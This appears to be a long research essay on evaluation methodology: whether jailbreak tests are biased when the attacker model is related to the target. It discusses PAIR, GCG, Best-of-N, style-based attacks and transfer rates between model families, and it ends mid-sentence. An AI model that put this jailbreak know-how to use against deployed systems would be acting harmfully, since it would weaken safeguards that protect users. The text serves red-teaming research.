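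c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × m

where p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1), the chance that two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong option. CAPA runs from −1 to 1. Zero means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a positive value means that their mistakes overlap more than that.

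In an invented test of 100 questions with four options each, two models each get 90 questions right and are always fully confident. Chance agreement for CAPA is therefore 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813.

| Overlap in mistakes | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| No question that both get wrong | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Both wrong on five questions, with different wrong answers | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Both wrong on five questions, with the same wrong answers | 0.44 | 0.46 |
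| Both wrong on the same ten questions, with the same wrong answers | 1 | 1 |

Measuring the similarity between models reveals connections that family labels don't capture. Judge models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even across families. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group, so that distillation or continued training within one company would not inflate the result. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. An attacker from a rival company may therefore still be similar to the model it tests, and this is probably a bigger problem for tests of leading models than for tests of weak ones.

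The same work also shows how easily an effect of ability can be mistaken for an effect of similarity. In one experiment, the team trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong models gained more where their mistakes differed from the weak model's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. But the accuracy gap between the two models also varied from pair to pair, and it accounted for much of this correlation. After the team controlled for the gap, the correlation shrank to −0.35, though it remained statistically significant.

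CAPA has not been validated as a measure of kinship for jailbreak tests. Goel and colleagues computed it from multiple-choice questions, and they say their results show correlation but not causation. Two models may confuse the same chemical formulas and still refuse different requests. A tester could measure shared weaknesses directly by applying error consistency to refusals, though only for the kinds of prompt tested. Suppose two models receive the same 100 attack prompts, of which 30 work on one model, 20 work on the other, and 15 work on both. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about six. Both models resist 65 prompts, so c_obs is 0.80, c_exp is 0.62, and k is about 0.47.

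### When a stronger attacker looks like a less related one

Under any definition of kinship, comparing a related attacker with an unrelated one also means comparing models that differ in their skill at writing jailbreaks. For example, in the July 2024 revision of the PAIR paper, Chao and colleagues attacked Vicuna with three models, using the same goals and query limit for each. The model sizes are as listed in the paper.

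| Attacker | Relation to Vicuna | Parameters | Goals achieved | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Shared data only | 56 billion | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna | Same model, new session | 13 billion | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's outputs | 175 billion | 69% | 28.6 |

Both relatives did worse than the outsider, but Chao and colleagues explain the results without reference to kinship. Mixtral is much larger than Vicuna. GPT-3.5 has safety training that the other two lack, which makes it less useful for writing attacks, and open models are generally easier to hold to the output format that PAIR requires. These differences would probably matter against an unrelated target too, so the results are weak evidence that kinship hinders an attacker.

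The ten-point gap between Mixtral and Vicuna as attackers is also fairly uncertain. If the two sets of results were independent samples of 100 goals each, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about zero to 20 points. Elsewhere in the same paper, Mixtral achieved 93% against Vicuna in what appears to be the same setup. Two runs of the same pair can apparently differ by five points, half the gap between the two attackers.

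### How much the capability gap explains

A much larger study, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, measured how strongly success depends on the attacker's ability. Alexander Panfilov and colleagues published it in May 2025 and revised it in February 2026 under the more modest title *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. The study covered more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets. The team first retrained the open-weight attackers so that refusals to write attacks would not hide their skill.

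More capable models made better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker's success also correlated with its scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. The researchers connect this with persuasion, since these attacks resemble one person trying to persuade another. If they are right, two attackers with the same overall score may differ in the persuasive skill these attacks depend on.

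To express the relationship as a formula, Panfilov and colleagues use log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% a logit of about 1, and 88% a logit of about 2. The capability gap δ is the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's. For each target, the team fitted a straight line relating the gap to the logit of the attack success rate:

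logit(ASR) = kδ + b

On a percentage scale, this line becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. The median line has a slope k of 1.73 and an intercept b of −0.79. When the attacker is as capable as its target, δ is 0 and the logit of the success rate is −0.79. The odds are e^−0.79, or 0.45, so the success rate is about 31%. When δ is −1, the logit is −1.73 − 0.79 = −2.52 and the success rate is about 7%. The table applies the line to an imaginary target that scores 73% on the benchmark.

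| Attacker's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | +1 | 72% |
| 73% | 0 | 31% |
| 50% | −1 | 7% |
| 27% | −2 | 1% |

Each one-unit increase in attacker capability multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. In PAIR's results on Vicuna, the gap between Vicuna's 78% as attacker and Mixtral's 88% is 0.73 in log-odds, and on the median line a difference of 0.42 in attacker capability would be enough to produce it. If Vicuna scored 30% on the benchmark, Mixtral would need only 39% to account for its whole lead. This is only a rough check, because the median line comes from other targets and a different experimental set-up, but it shows that a modest advantage in skill could produce a result that looks like a disadvantage from sharing a family with the target.

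The median is also a poor guide to any particular target. A target with unusually thorough safety training would have a lower intercept, so attackers would succeed less often at every gap. Because the team fitted a separate line to each target, only the attacker changes along a line, and the target's robustness does not distort the slope.

Panfilov and colleagues modeled attack success using only the capability gap, both in their main analysis and in the appendix on the fitted lines. They included no term for whether the attacker and target belong to the same family. When a model attacks itself, the gap is zero, or nearly zero if retraining changed the attacker's score. An unrelated attacker with the same benchmark score has the same gap, so the line predicts the same success rate for both. An effect of family would appear in these data only as scatter, with related attackers tending to fall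 on one side of their targets' lines.

The study's design would still allow someone to look for such an effect, because 22 open-weight models served both as targets, in their original form, and as attackers, after retraining. They could form up to 484 attacker-target pairs, 22 of which would pit a retrained model against its original. Without that analysis, the study is strong evidence that an attacker's capability matters, but it provides no evidence for or against an effect of kinship.

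### The crossed design

To separate kinship from skill, the tester needs to see how each attacker performs against targets to which it is not related. In a crossed design, every attacker attacks every target, and the tester fits the model

logit P(success) = attacker effect + target effect + γ if the two are related

The attacker effect is an attacker's skill across all targets, and the target effect is how easily a target gives way across all attackers. γ (gamma) is the advantage or disadvantage of related pairs that these two effects don't explain. A negative γ means that related attackers succeed less often than expected from their skill, which makes a target look safer when its own relative tests it. A positive γ has the opposite effect.

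Take two unrelated models, A and B, each of which attacks both itself and the other. The success rates are invented.

| Attacker | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% (logit −1.39) | 50% (logit 0) |
| B | 40% (logit −0.41) | 30% (logit −0.85) |

1. Add the logits of the two self-attacks: −1.39 − 0.85 = −2.23, before rounding the individual terms. The sum contains both attacker effects, both target effects and γ twice.
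2. Add the logits of the two attacks on the other model: 0 − 0.41 = −0.41. This sum contains the same attacker and target effects, but no γ.
3. Subtract the second sum from the first. The attacker and target effects cancel, leaving 2γ = −1.83.
4. Halve the result: γ is about −0.91.

Since e^−0.91 is about 0.40, kinship multiplies the odds of success by 0.40 in this example. Without it, A would have succeeded against itself 38% of the time instead of 20%, and B against itself 52% of the time instead of 30%. This effect cannot be seen in the averages, since both attackers have an average success rate of 35% and nearly equal fitted attacker effects.

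Suppose the tester had only model A as a target. The results would be 20% for the related attacker and 40% for the unrelated one, a difference of −0.98 in log-odds. That difference equals A's skill as an attacker minus B's, plus γ. The two attackers could be equally skilled, with γ equal to −0.98, or A could be a weaker attacker, with γ equal to zero. A could even be so much weaker that the difference is negative despite a positive γ. Testing more goals would measure the −0.98 more precisely but wouldn't separate the difference in skill from γ. Chao and colleagues' comparison of attackers on Vicuna has this limitation.

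A tester could replace B as the second target with a third model, C, that is unrelated to either attacker. The difference between A's and B's results against C would estimate their difference in skill, and subtracting it from the difference between their results against A would leave γ. This helps when B's provider permits B's use as an attacker but gives outsiders no suitable way to test it.

### From four cells to a usable estimate

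Two models and four success rates are enough to calculate γ, but not to check the equation. With one attacker fixed as the reference point, the equation has four quantities to estimate from four results, so it will fit any results perfectly. The calculated γ also includes any effect peculiar to one pairing. If A favours role-playing prompts and B is weak against role-play, A will do unusually well against B, and sharing a family will appear to make attacks less successful.

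More families make such coincidences less influential. Six models from three families, with every model in both roles, give 36 success rates. The tester has to estimate six attacker effects, six target effects and γ, less one for the reference point, which makes 12 quantities. With the other 24 results, the tester can check how well the equation fits and whether one odd pairing is responsible for the estimate of γ. A larger grid also allows separate values of γ for a self-attack, a shared base model and training on another model's outputs. Alternatively, the tester can replace the yes-or-no relation with a similarity score such as CAPA and estimate how success changes as similarity rises.

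Panfilov and colleagues use a closely related equation. If every target had the same slope, it would be a crossed model with a benchmark score in place of the attacker effect and γ fixed at zero. For studying kinship, it is safer to estimate the attacker effects from the attacks themselves, because a benchmark score may miss some of the skill of writing jailbreaks. If that missing skill were more common in one family, γ would absorb its effect.

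Sampling error in γ is larger than many testers expect, because all four rates contribute to it. With 100 independent goals in each cell of the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about −1.34 to −0.49, so kinship multiplies the odds by between 0.26 and 0.62. With 20 goals per cell, the interval would include zero, even though self-attacks succeeded at half the rate of the other attacks in one column of the table. In practice, the tester would use the same goals in every cell and account for differences in their difficulty.

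### Keeping query budgets and refusals equal

The calculation works only if related and unrelated pairs are tested with the same goals, instructions and judge. A judge biased towards one family could by itself create an apparent kinship effect. Differences in query budgets and refusals also matter, but are easier to overlook.

A developer can usually query its own models more cheaply than a competitor's, so it may allow more attempts to attacker models from the target's family. Any increase in successful jailbreaks from the extra attempts would then look like an effect of sharing a family.

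Even with equal budgets, γ depends on how large the budget is. Suppose that a related attacker has a 2% chance of success per attempt and an equally skilled unrelated attacker has a 4% chance. On a single attempt, kinship multiplies the odds of success by 0.49. After 50 independent attempts, the success rates are 64% and 87%, and kinship multiplies the odds by 0.26. Studies should therefore report the number of attempts with any estimate of γ, because estimates made with different budgets may differ even when the models and their success rates per attempt are the same.

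Refusals by the attacker cause a less obvious error. If an attacker declines to write half its prompts regardless of the target, the attacker effect corrects for this only in part. Suppose A and B are equally skilled and kinship has no effect, with both attackers succeeding on 50% of goals against A and 80% against B. Then A starts refusing half its goals, chosen without regard to difficulty. Its success rates fall to 25% against itself and 40% against B. The calculation now gives a γ of +0.35, as though kinship multiplied the odds of success by 1.4. Halving both rates lowers A's log-odds more against B, the easier target, so A's attacks on itself look better than they should.

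Researchers can report how often each attacker refuses and estimate γ only from goals for which every attacker produced a usable prompt. This excludes any goal that even one attacker refuses, so the remaining goals are likely to be the milder ones. Panfilov and colleagues instead retrained the attackers until they stopped refusing, which keeps the severe goals but changes the relation under study. The attacker is then no longer the same model as its target. It has the same base but different later training, and the retraining may have altered other behaviors along with the refusals. A developer that wants to know how well its released model can attack itself has to use the released model, refusals included, and report the refusal rate separately.

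## Whether a model handles its own wording more easily

If a crossed design showed that related attackers succeed less often than their skill predicts, the tester would still not know why. One possible explanation is that a target copes better with prompts worded as it would have worded them. This explanation needs three premises:

1. Each language model writes in a recognisable and narrow style.
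2. A model handles text in its own style better than other models do.
3. Handling a harmful request better includes refusing it more reliably.

If all three premises are true, attacks written by a related model will make the target look safer than it is. The evidence for the first premise is good. The second holds in some tests, though the effect is small for ordinary English text, and the third has very little support.

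### How recognisable a model's style is

A classifier can usually identify which language model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered the accuracy, so much of the difference between the models is in which words they use. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model rephrased the answers.

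Text from related models is harder to tell apart. The same method reached 96.3% accuracy on four open-weight models from different developers but only 59.8% on four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would have given 25%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with 80.4% accuracy in naming the family and 49.6% in naming the individual model. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), a detector trained on one model's text detected almost as large a share of the text from that model's relatives, but the share fell by 62 percentage points for other families. Models with a shared base can still differ in style. Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time.

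Most of these texts were free answers to ordinary prompts, whereas an attacker has to preserve the meaning of a request and follow a tester's instructions. In *Beyond Via* (2026), models polished abstracts that people had written, which is closer to paraphrasing. A classifier told pairs of models apart 80% to 90% of the time and picked the right one of four classes about 60% of the time. A paraphrase attack therefore probably has a weaker signature than free writing, but still a detectable one.

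Model-written prompts also seem to be narrower than human ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people, all playing the user in the same 165 tasks with the same assistant. The models behaved more uniformly and cooperatively, and they pushed back less when a conversation went wrong. An attacker model with these habits would miss much of what people try, whether or not it was related to the target.

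### Translation tests that models wrote for themselves

Researchers have tested the second premise by having models write tests and then take them. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. For each language direction, each model wrote 200 texts, following instructions to vary the topic, length and style. All three models then translated the texts, and the model that had written them graded the translations. The main results come from translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish.

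The team turned the grades into ranks, with 1 the best, and defined the self-bias of a model Mᵢ as

bias(Mᵢ) = θ(Mᵢ, Mᵢ) − average of θ(Mᵢ, Mₒ) over the other models Mₒ

where θ(Mᵢ, Mₒ) is the average rank of Mᵢ's translations on the test that Mₒ wrote and graded. A negative bias means that a model ranks better on its own test than on its rivals' tests. The researchers also ran a version in which MetricX-QE, an automatic measure of translation quality unrelated to the three models, did the grading. In that version, a model's only possible advantage was having written the texts.

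| Model | Rank on its own test | Average rank on the other two tests | Bias from writing and grading | Bias from writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.483 | −0.261 | −0.124 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.222 | 1.516 | −0.294 | −0.239 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.123 | 1.673 | −0.550 | −0.093 |

Every model came first on its own test. The last column is the relevant one for a jailbreak test with an independent judge, and it shows an advantage of between a tenth and a quarter of a place in a ranking of three. Even that may overstate the benefit of familiar wording, because ranks are relative. If GPT-4.1 and Claude each do unusually well on their own tests, Gemini ranks lower on those tests, and its own test then looks more favourable to it.

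Xu and colleagues trace the bias to repetitive writing. They measured the similarity of texts with chrF, which scores the overlap between short sequences of characters. For each text, they averaged its five highest scores against a set of other texts, then averaged the results over all of a model's texts. In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.78 against one another, 32.28 against Gemini's and 31.63 against Claude's, although the texts covered many subjects. Gemini's texts were also more similar to one another than to another model's, and so were Claude's.

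To test whether this sameness contributes to the bias, the team selected the 50 most repetitive and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba. With MetricX-QE as the grader, Gemini's bias was −0.240 on the repetitive texts and −0.170 on the varied ones, GPT-4.1's was −0.296 and −0.195, and Claude's was −0.205 and 0.045. The advantage was smaller on the varied texts for all three models, but it disappeared only for Claude.

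Kurdish was an exception to the general result, because Gemini showed almost no bias there (0.005). Xu and colleagues suggest that models know Kurdish better than the other three languages and so write it with more variety. The results for GPT-4.1 and Claude fit this explanation. Both still favoured themselves in Kurdish (−0.150 and −0.425), but less than in the other three languages.

The effect nearly disappeared when the models wrote in English. For English texts to be translated into Bemba and Aymara, the bias from writing alone was 0.02 for Gemini, 0.05 for GPT-4.1 and −0.08 for Claude. The researchers also had the models write and grade open-ended questions for chatbots. They describe the bias on English questions as near zero, which fits Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005). GPT-4.1's bias was −0.205, about the same as its −0.218 in Bemba, though the English figure was not statistically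 significant.

These results suggest that being related to the attacker would make little difference to how a model handles the wording of English attacks. Some of the advantage in the other languages came from faulty text, which an attack in fluent English would not contain. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba repeated a phrase over and over. When Gemini translated its own faulty Aymara texts, 90.4% of its translations kept the repetition, compared with 94.2% for each of the other two models.

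Some jailbreak tests use languages that models write badly. A wording effect is more plausible in those tests, but success is also harder to measure. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that attacks in such languages had an average success rate of 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% according to a model judge. A judging error that large would hide any plausible effect of wording.

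### How much rewording adds

A model's advantage on its own test may come from the wording, the choice of subjects or the answer key. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) separated these three sources in *SILENCER*. To reduce the effect of a test's difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. A model's self-bias is this relative score on the test it wrote minus its relative score on a human-written test. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60% on both kinds of test, the bias in mathematics would equal about six percentage points.

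The team then gave the tested model responsibility for one part of the test at a time.

| Part that came from the tested model | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key for human-written questions | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Subject matter of the questions, with another model supplying the wording and the key | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wording of human-written questions, with the human answer key | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |

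The parts add up to more than the total because the team measured each one separately. The answer key contributes most to the self-bias, because a model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to repeat it on the test, and the key then marks it as correct. An attack prompt has no answer key, so this part of the bias doesn't arise when a model writes jailbreaks.

The human-written test that the tested model reworded is the closest analogue to a paraphrase attack. If reference models scored 60%, the rewording would add about 1.2 percentage points to the tested model's score in mathematics and 0.4 in language understanding. A jailbreak test with 100 goals could not reliably detect differences that small. Yuan and colleagues also had models paraphrase one another's questions at random to mix their styles. In the main experiment, this reduced self-bias from 0.1205 to 0.1074 in mathematics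 and from 0.0802 to 0.0759 in language understanding, and left it almost unchanged in commonsense reasoning.

### Confidence and self-recognition

A model may process its own text differently even when its score hardly changes. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of a model's predictions as it read, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next word. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to 20 questions, some written by Llama itself and some by four other models. Entropy was lowest on Llama's own answers, even when they appeared in the user's turn, which is where a target receives an attack.

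When another comparison placed the texts in the assistant's turn, each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in Llama's base version, so it appears to come from later training, and two models with a common base but different later training may not share it. Lower entropy shows that a model is more confident about the next word, but not that it understands a request better, let alone that it is more likely to refuse.

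A model can respond this way to familiar text without recognizing the text as its own. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models were asked which of them had written a passage, and they did little better than chance. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes whether models can recognize their own text as contested, since other studies found recognition above chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models picked the answer they considered best, regardless of who wrote it. The dispute matters little for jailbreak tests, because nobody asks the target model who wrote the prompt.

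*Lost in Simulation* (2026) ran simulated conversations with GPT-4o as the assistant and varied the model that played the customer. GPT-4o completed slightly more tasks with another GPT-4o as the customer than with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is generally considered the stronger model. This might be because the customer and assistant were the same model, but it might also reflect the customer model's skill. Switching the customer from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 changed the success rate by nearly nine points, though neither is related to GPT-4o. With only one assistant, the comparison cannot separate the two explanations, a limitation it shares with PAIR's results on Vicuna.

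### Why familiar wording might not lead to refusal

The third premise does not follow from any of these results, because they concern accuracy, confidence and completed tasks. A model that understands a translation or mathematics question better will usually give a better answer, but better understanding of a jailbreak prompt could make the jailbreak either more or less likely to succeed.

Suppose an attacker hides a request for help folding a paper aeroplane in a story about a classroom. A target that finds the phrasing easy to follow may notice the forbidden request sooner and refuse. But if it complies, it may also give clearer and more accurate instructions. And if its training paired that kind of phrasing with harmless requests, the familiar wording may make it more likely to comply.

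Some evidence supports this last possibility. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) separates the subject of each of 2,134 harmful requests, taken from seven benchmarks, from the words that set the form of the answer. In the aeroplane example, the subject would be "folding a paper aeroplane" and the style pattern would be "write a list of steps for". Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full requests than with the subjects alone. That comparison is not entirely fair, because a bare phrase may not ask for anything. But in the OLMo family, the style patterns of successful requests also shared more word pairs with the models' instruction-tuning data than those of failed requests did.

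A second experiment by the same team gives better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions, which asked for lists in one version and poems in another. Each copy became much more likely to comply with harmful requests in the style it had trained on. When the team added a few safety examples in the same style, the model kept refusing such requests. Whether a familiar style helps an attacker therefore seems to depend on how the model learned to respond to it. The experiment used lists and poems rather than a model's own phrasing, but it shows that familiarity does not always make a target safer.

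Unfamiliar wording can also weaken refusals. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) achieved high success rates with random changes such as shuffled or capitalised text, though they sampled up to 10,000 versions of a prompt. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), substituting words, a much smaller change, reduced refusals of harmful prompts by 7.6 percentage points in the largest Qwen3.5 model tested and by up to 19.5 points in the smaller ones. Yet the share of responses that a separate model rated harmful rose by at most 2.6 points. A study of wording should therefore count harmful answers as well as refusals, since a model can stop refusing without giving the forbidden help.

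Researchers can also control how unusual an attack's wording is. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a version of PAIR in which the attacker must try again if a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its wording is, exceeds a limit. This excludes garbled prompts, but it would not distinguish the target's style from another model's fluent prose, because n-gram perplexity depends on how common short sequences of text are, not on the target's own predictions.

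A direct test of the third premise would use a crossed design in which several models reword the same harmful requests. None of the experiments above used this design to measure refusals, so they do not establish even the direction of the effect.

Having an unrelated model reword every prompt may not fully remove the related attacker's style. Sun and colleagues could still identify the original source after such rewriting, and Xu and colleagues warn that the second model may add its own stylistic patterns.

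### Prompts kept because a model failed on them

Familiar wording might make the target model look safer. But if the tester keeps only the attack prompts that worked against it, the target looks weaker, and related models can too.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied question selection in ordinary language tests. They used 18 pretrained models and four existing datasets, so no model wrote any of the questions. They treated each model in turn as the "adversary" and filtered the questions as follows.

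1. They partly trained the adversary on the task and used it to convert each question into a list of numbers.
2. They trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists.
3. They removed the test questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly.
4. They repeated the process until a round removed too few questions to be worth continuing.

The questions that remained were hard for all the models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. Filtering hurt models most when they shared the adversary's pretrained base, even though the team had fine-tuned them separately. Nearly all of these models fell in the rankings, usually by several places, and none rose, though the weakest had little or no room to fall.

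The same pattern appeared in ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model, which was RoBERTa-Large in the second and third rounds. Phang and colleagues trained various models on other data and tested them on these questions. Most scored about as well as chance, but their version of RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. Because people wrote the questions, the model's own style could not have caused this result. The researchers caution that they had few datasets of this kind to examine.

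Jailbreak collections are often selected in the same way. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 attack prompts work on one model, 20 work on a second, and 15 work on both. The table shows how the attack success rate on the second model depends on which prompts the tester keeps. On a third model, 20 of the 100 prompts also work, but they overlap with the first model's 30 only as much as chance would produce.

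| Prompts in the set | First model | Second model, with shared weaknesses | Third model, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| The 30 that worked on the first model | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| The 70 that failed on the first model | 0% | 7% | 20% |

The second and third models are equally robust on the full set. But the second appears far weaker if a tester replays only the saved successes, and far safer if a developer discards every prompt that worked on the first model. Neither distortion depends on which model wrote the prompts. A tester using a saved attack set therefore needs to know which model each prompt succeeded against, as well as which model wrote it.

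PAIR and TAP both write and select prompts, because they stop at the first success. If a related attacker's wording put it at a disadvantage, it would find fewer successful prompts, but a collection of its successes would not show how many of its prompts had failed. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models to reduce the disadvantage to any one of them. Gray Swan's practice of keeping attacks that worked on several models has a similar effect, but it cannot protect a model whose relatives make up most of the group.

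The 2021 evidence comes from classifiers much smaller than current chatbots and concerns wrong answers rather than refusals, so the size of the effect may differ here. But the reasoning applies wherever models share weaknesses, and it also applies to the judge's mistakes. Phang and colleagues found that their filter favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, and filtering attacks by a judge's verdict would similarly favour false successes. If 50 of 1,000 prompts really work and the judge wrongly passes 5% of the other 950, nearly half of the saved prompts will not be jailbreaks.

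## Whether a related model makes a stronger or a weaker attacker

A model related to the target could be a stronger attacker than an unrelated one, because it shares the target's weaknesses and may be able to find them. It could also be weaker, because it seldom writes the kinds of prompts that would expose those weaknesses, or because it treats the task as harmful and refuses it or does it badly.

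The argument that a related model makes a stronger attacker holds only if related models share weaknesses, and the attacker can identify those weaknesses and uses that knowledge when it writes jailbreaks. Most of the evidence is about shared weaknesses.

A related model could share the target's weaknesses and still be a weaker attacker, if it seldom tests them. Suppose a target gives instructions for folding a paper aeroplane in reply to 40% of prompts that wrap the request in a story, and 5% of prompts that claim official authority. An attacker that uses stories in 80% of its attempts and claims authority in the rest will succeed 33% of the time (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%). If it uses stories in only 20% of its attempts, its success rate falls to 12%. If a developer trained all its models to avoid a certain kind of story, a related model might almost never write one, and nobody would discover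 that such stories work on the target.

Perez and colleagues warned of this problem, but they used only Gopher models, so their results could not show whether related models have worse blind spots than unrelated ones. An attacker's instructions can also remove some blind spots. PAIR's templates do this by prescribing approaches that the attacker might not have chosen by default.

### Whether prompts that work on a model also work on its relatives

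The idea that jailbreaks transfer better between related models goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023), the paper that introduced GCG. Strings of tokens optimised on Vicuna and other open models also worked on commercial chatbots, and far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations might explain the difference. But GPT-3.5 may just have been the easier target. With Mixtral as the attacker, which has no known connection to either model, PAIR also succeeded far more often against GPT-3.5 than against Claude 2.

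A better test keeps the target fixed and changes the source, the model on which the attack was developed. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) optimised GCG prompts on several released models and ran them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts from a target's own parent model worked significantly better than prompts from other models. The parent also had the advantage in most cases when the team used its own, stronger attack.

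In the one exception the team describes, prompts developed on Qwen-7B-Chat worked better on models fine-tuned from DeepSeek-7B-Chat than on Qwen's own descendants. The DeepSeek descendants seem to have been easy targets in general. Prompts developed on the model from which the target was fine-tuned succeeded 89.0% of the time on DeepSeek's descendants, compared with 67.2% to 75.8% on the descendants of three other models. One would expect such an exception if both kinship and the target's general vulnerability affect transfer.

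The models in these tests were very closely related. Developers had given the parent models safety training before releasing them, so the fine-tuned versions inherited their refusals as well as their knowledge of language. Vicuna and the official chat version of Llama 2, which differed widely in their resistance to PAIR, are less closely related because they share only a base model.

Similarity between the models mattered even more in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer and colleagues (2024). They optimised images to make vision-language models comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models used to develop them but hardly ever on others. They transferred partially only between near-identical models, such as two that started from the same weights and had slightly different training data.

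GCG strings and optimised images are unlike the fluent prompts that an attacker model writes. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes a closer case, attackers trained to jailbreak a target over a conversation. It reports that an attacker trained against a single target often did better on that target's family than on other families. An attacker trained against OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 84% of goals against that model, 75% against the larger gpt-oss-120b, 76% against GPT-4.1-mini and 71% against GPT-4o. An attacker trained against a small Qwen model succeeded on only 43% of goals against gpt-oss-20b.

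These rates are consistent with shared weaknesses, but the comparison between families also changes the target. Attributing the 71% rate against GPT-4o to relatedness would require knowing how the Qwen-trained attacker did against GPT-4o. An attacker trained against Google's Gemma 3 27B succeeded on 77% of goals against that model and 81% against the smaller Gemma 3 4B. Closer relatedness can't explain the higher rate against the 4B model, because the attacker was trained against the 27B model itself. The 4B model was probably just easier to jailbreak.

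### Allowing for the target's general vulnerability

The choice of measure can even change which direction of transfer looks stronger. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trained a program to choose attack strategies against either Llama 3 or Mistral, then ran it on the other model without retraining. The program trained on Llama 3 had a higher success rate against Mistral than the program trained on Mistral had against Llama 3. But the program trained on Mistral gave the greater proportional improvement over WildTeaming, an existing attack method, because WildTeaming succeeded less often against Llama 3.

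A larger set of results allows a rough correction for differences in how vulnerable the targets are. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised attacks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, converted them into ordinary text, and ran them on 45 other models, ten of them also Qwen models. For each target, they report the transfer success rates of two versions of the attack and the average of the two. The mean of those averages within each group is 47.6% for the Qwen targets, 46.1% for the 26 other open-weight targets, and 31.6% for the nine closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

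The 35 targets outside the Qwen family averaged 42.3%, so the Qwen models look about five points more vulnerable to attacks from a relative. Most of this gap comes from the closed models, which may have additional filters. The five targets from the source's own generation, Qwen2.5, averaged 44.3%, and the five from the newer Qwen3.5 averaged 50.9%, so the closer relatives were not more vulnerable.

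Wu and colleagues also report how often the starting prompts worked on each of 11 similarly sized models before any optimisation. This success rate is a reasonable measure of how easily each model can be jailbroken.

| Target | Success of the starting prompts | Success of the transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% |
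| ChatGLM3-6B | 22.3% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% |
| Dolphin-2.2.1 | 29.4% | 50.9% |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 35.2% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 38.4% | 63.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 39.6% | 64.8% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Zephyr were almost equally easy to jailbreak at the start, and the transferred attacks worked on them almost equally often, though only one of them is a Qwen model. The same holds for the table as a whole. A straight line fitted to the nine models outside the Qwen family is

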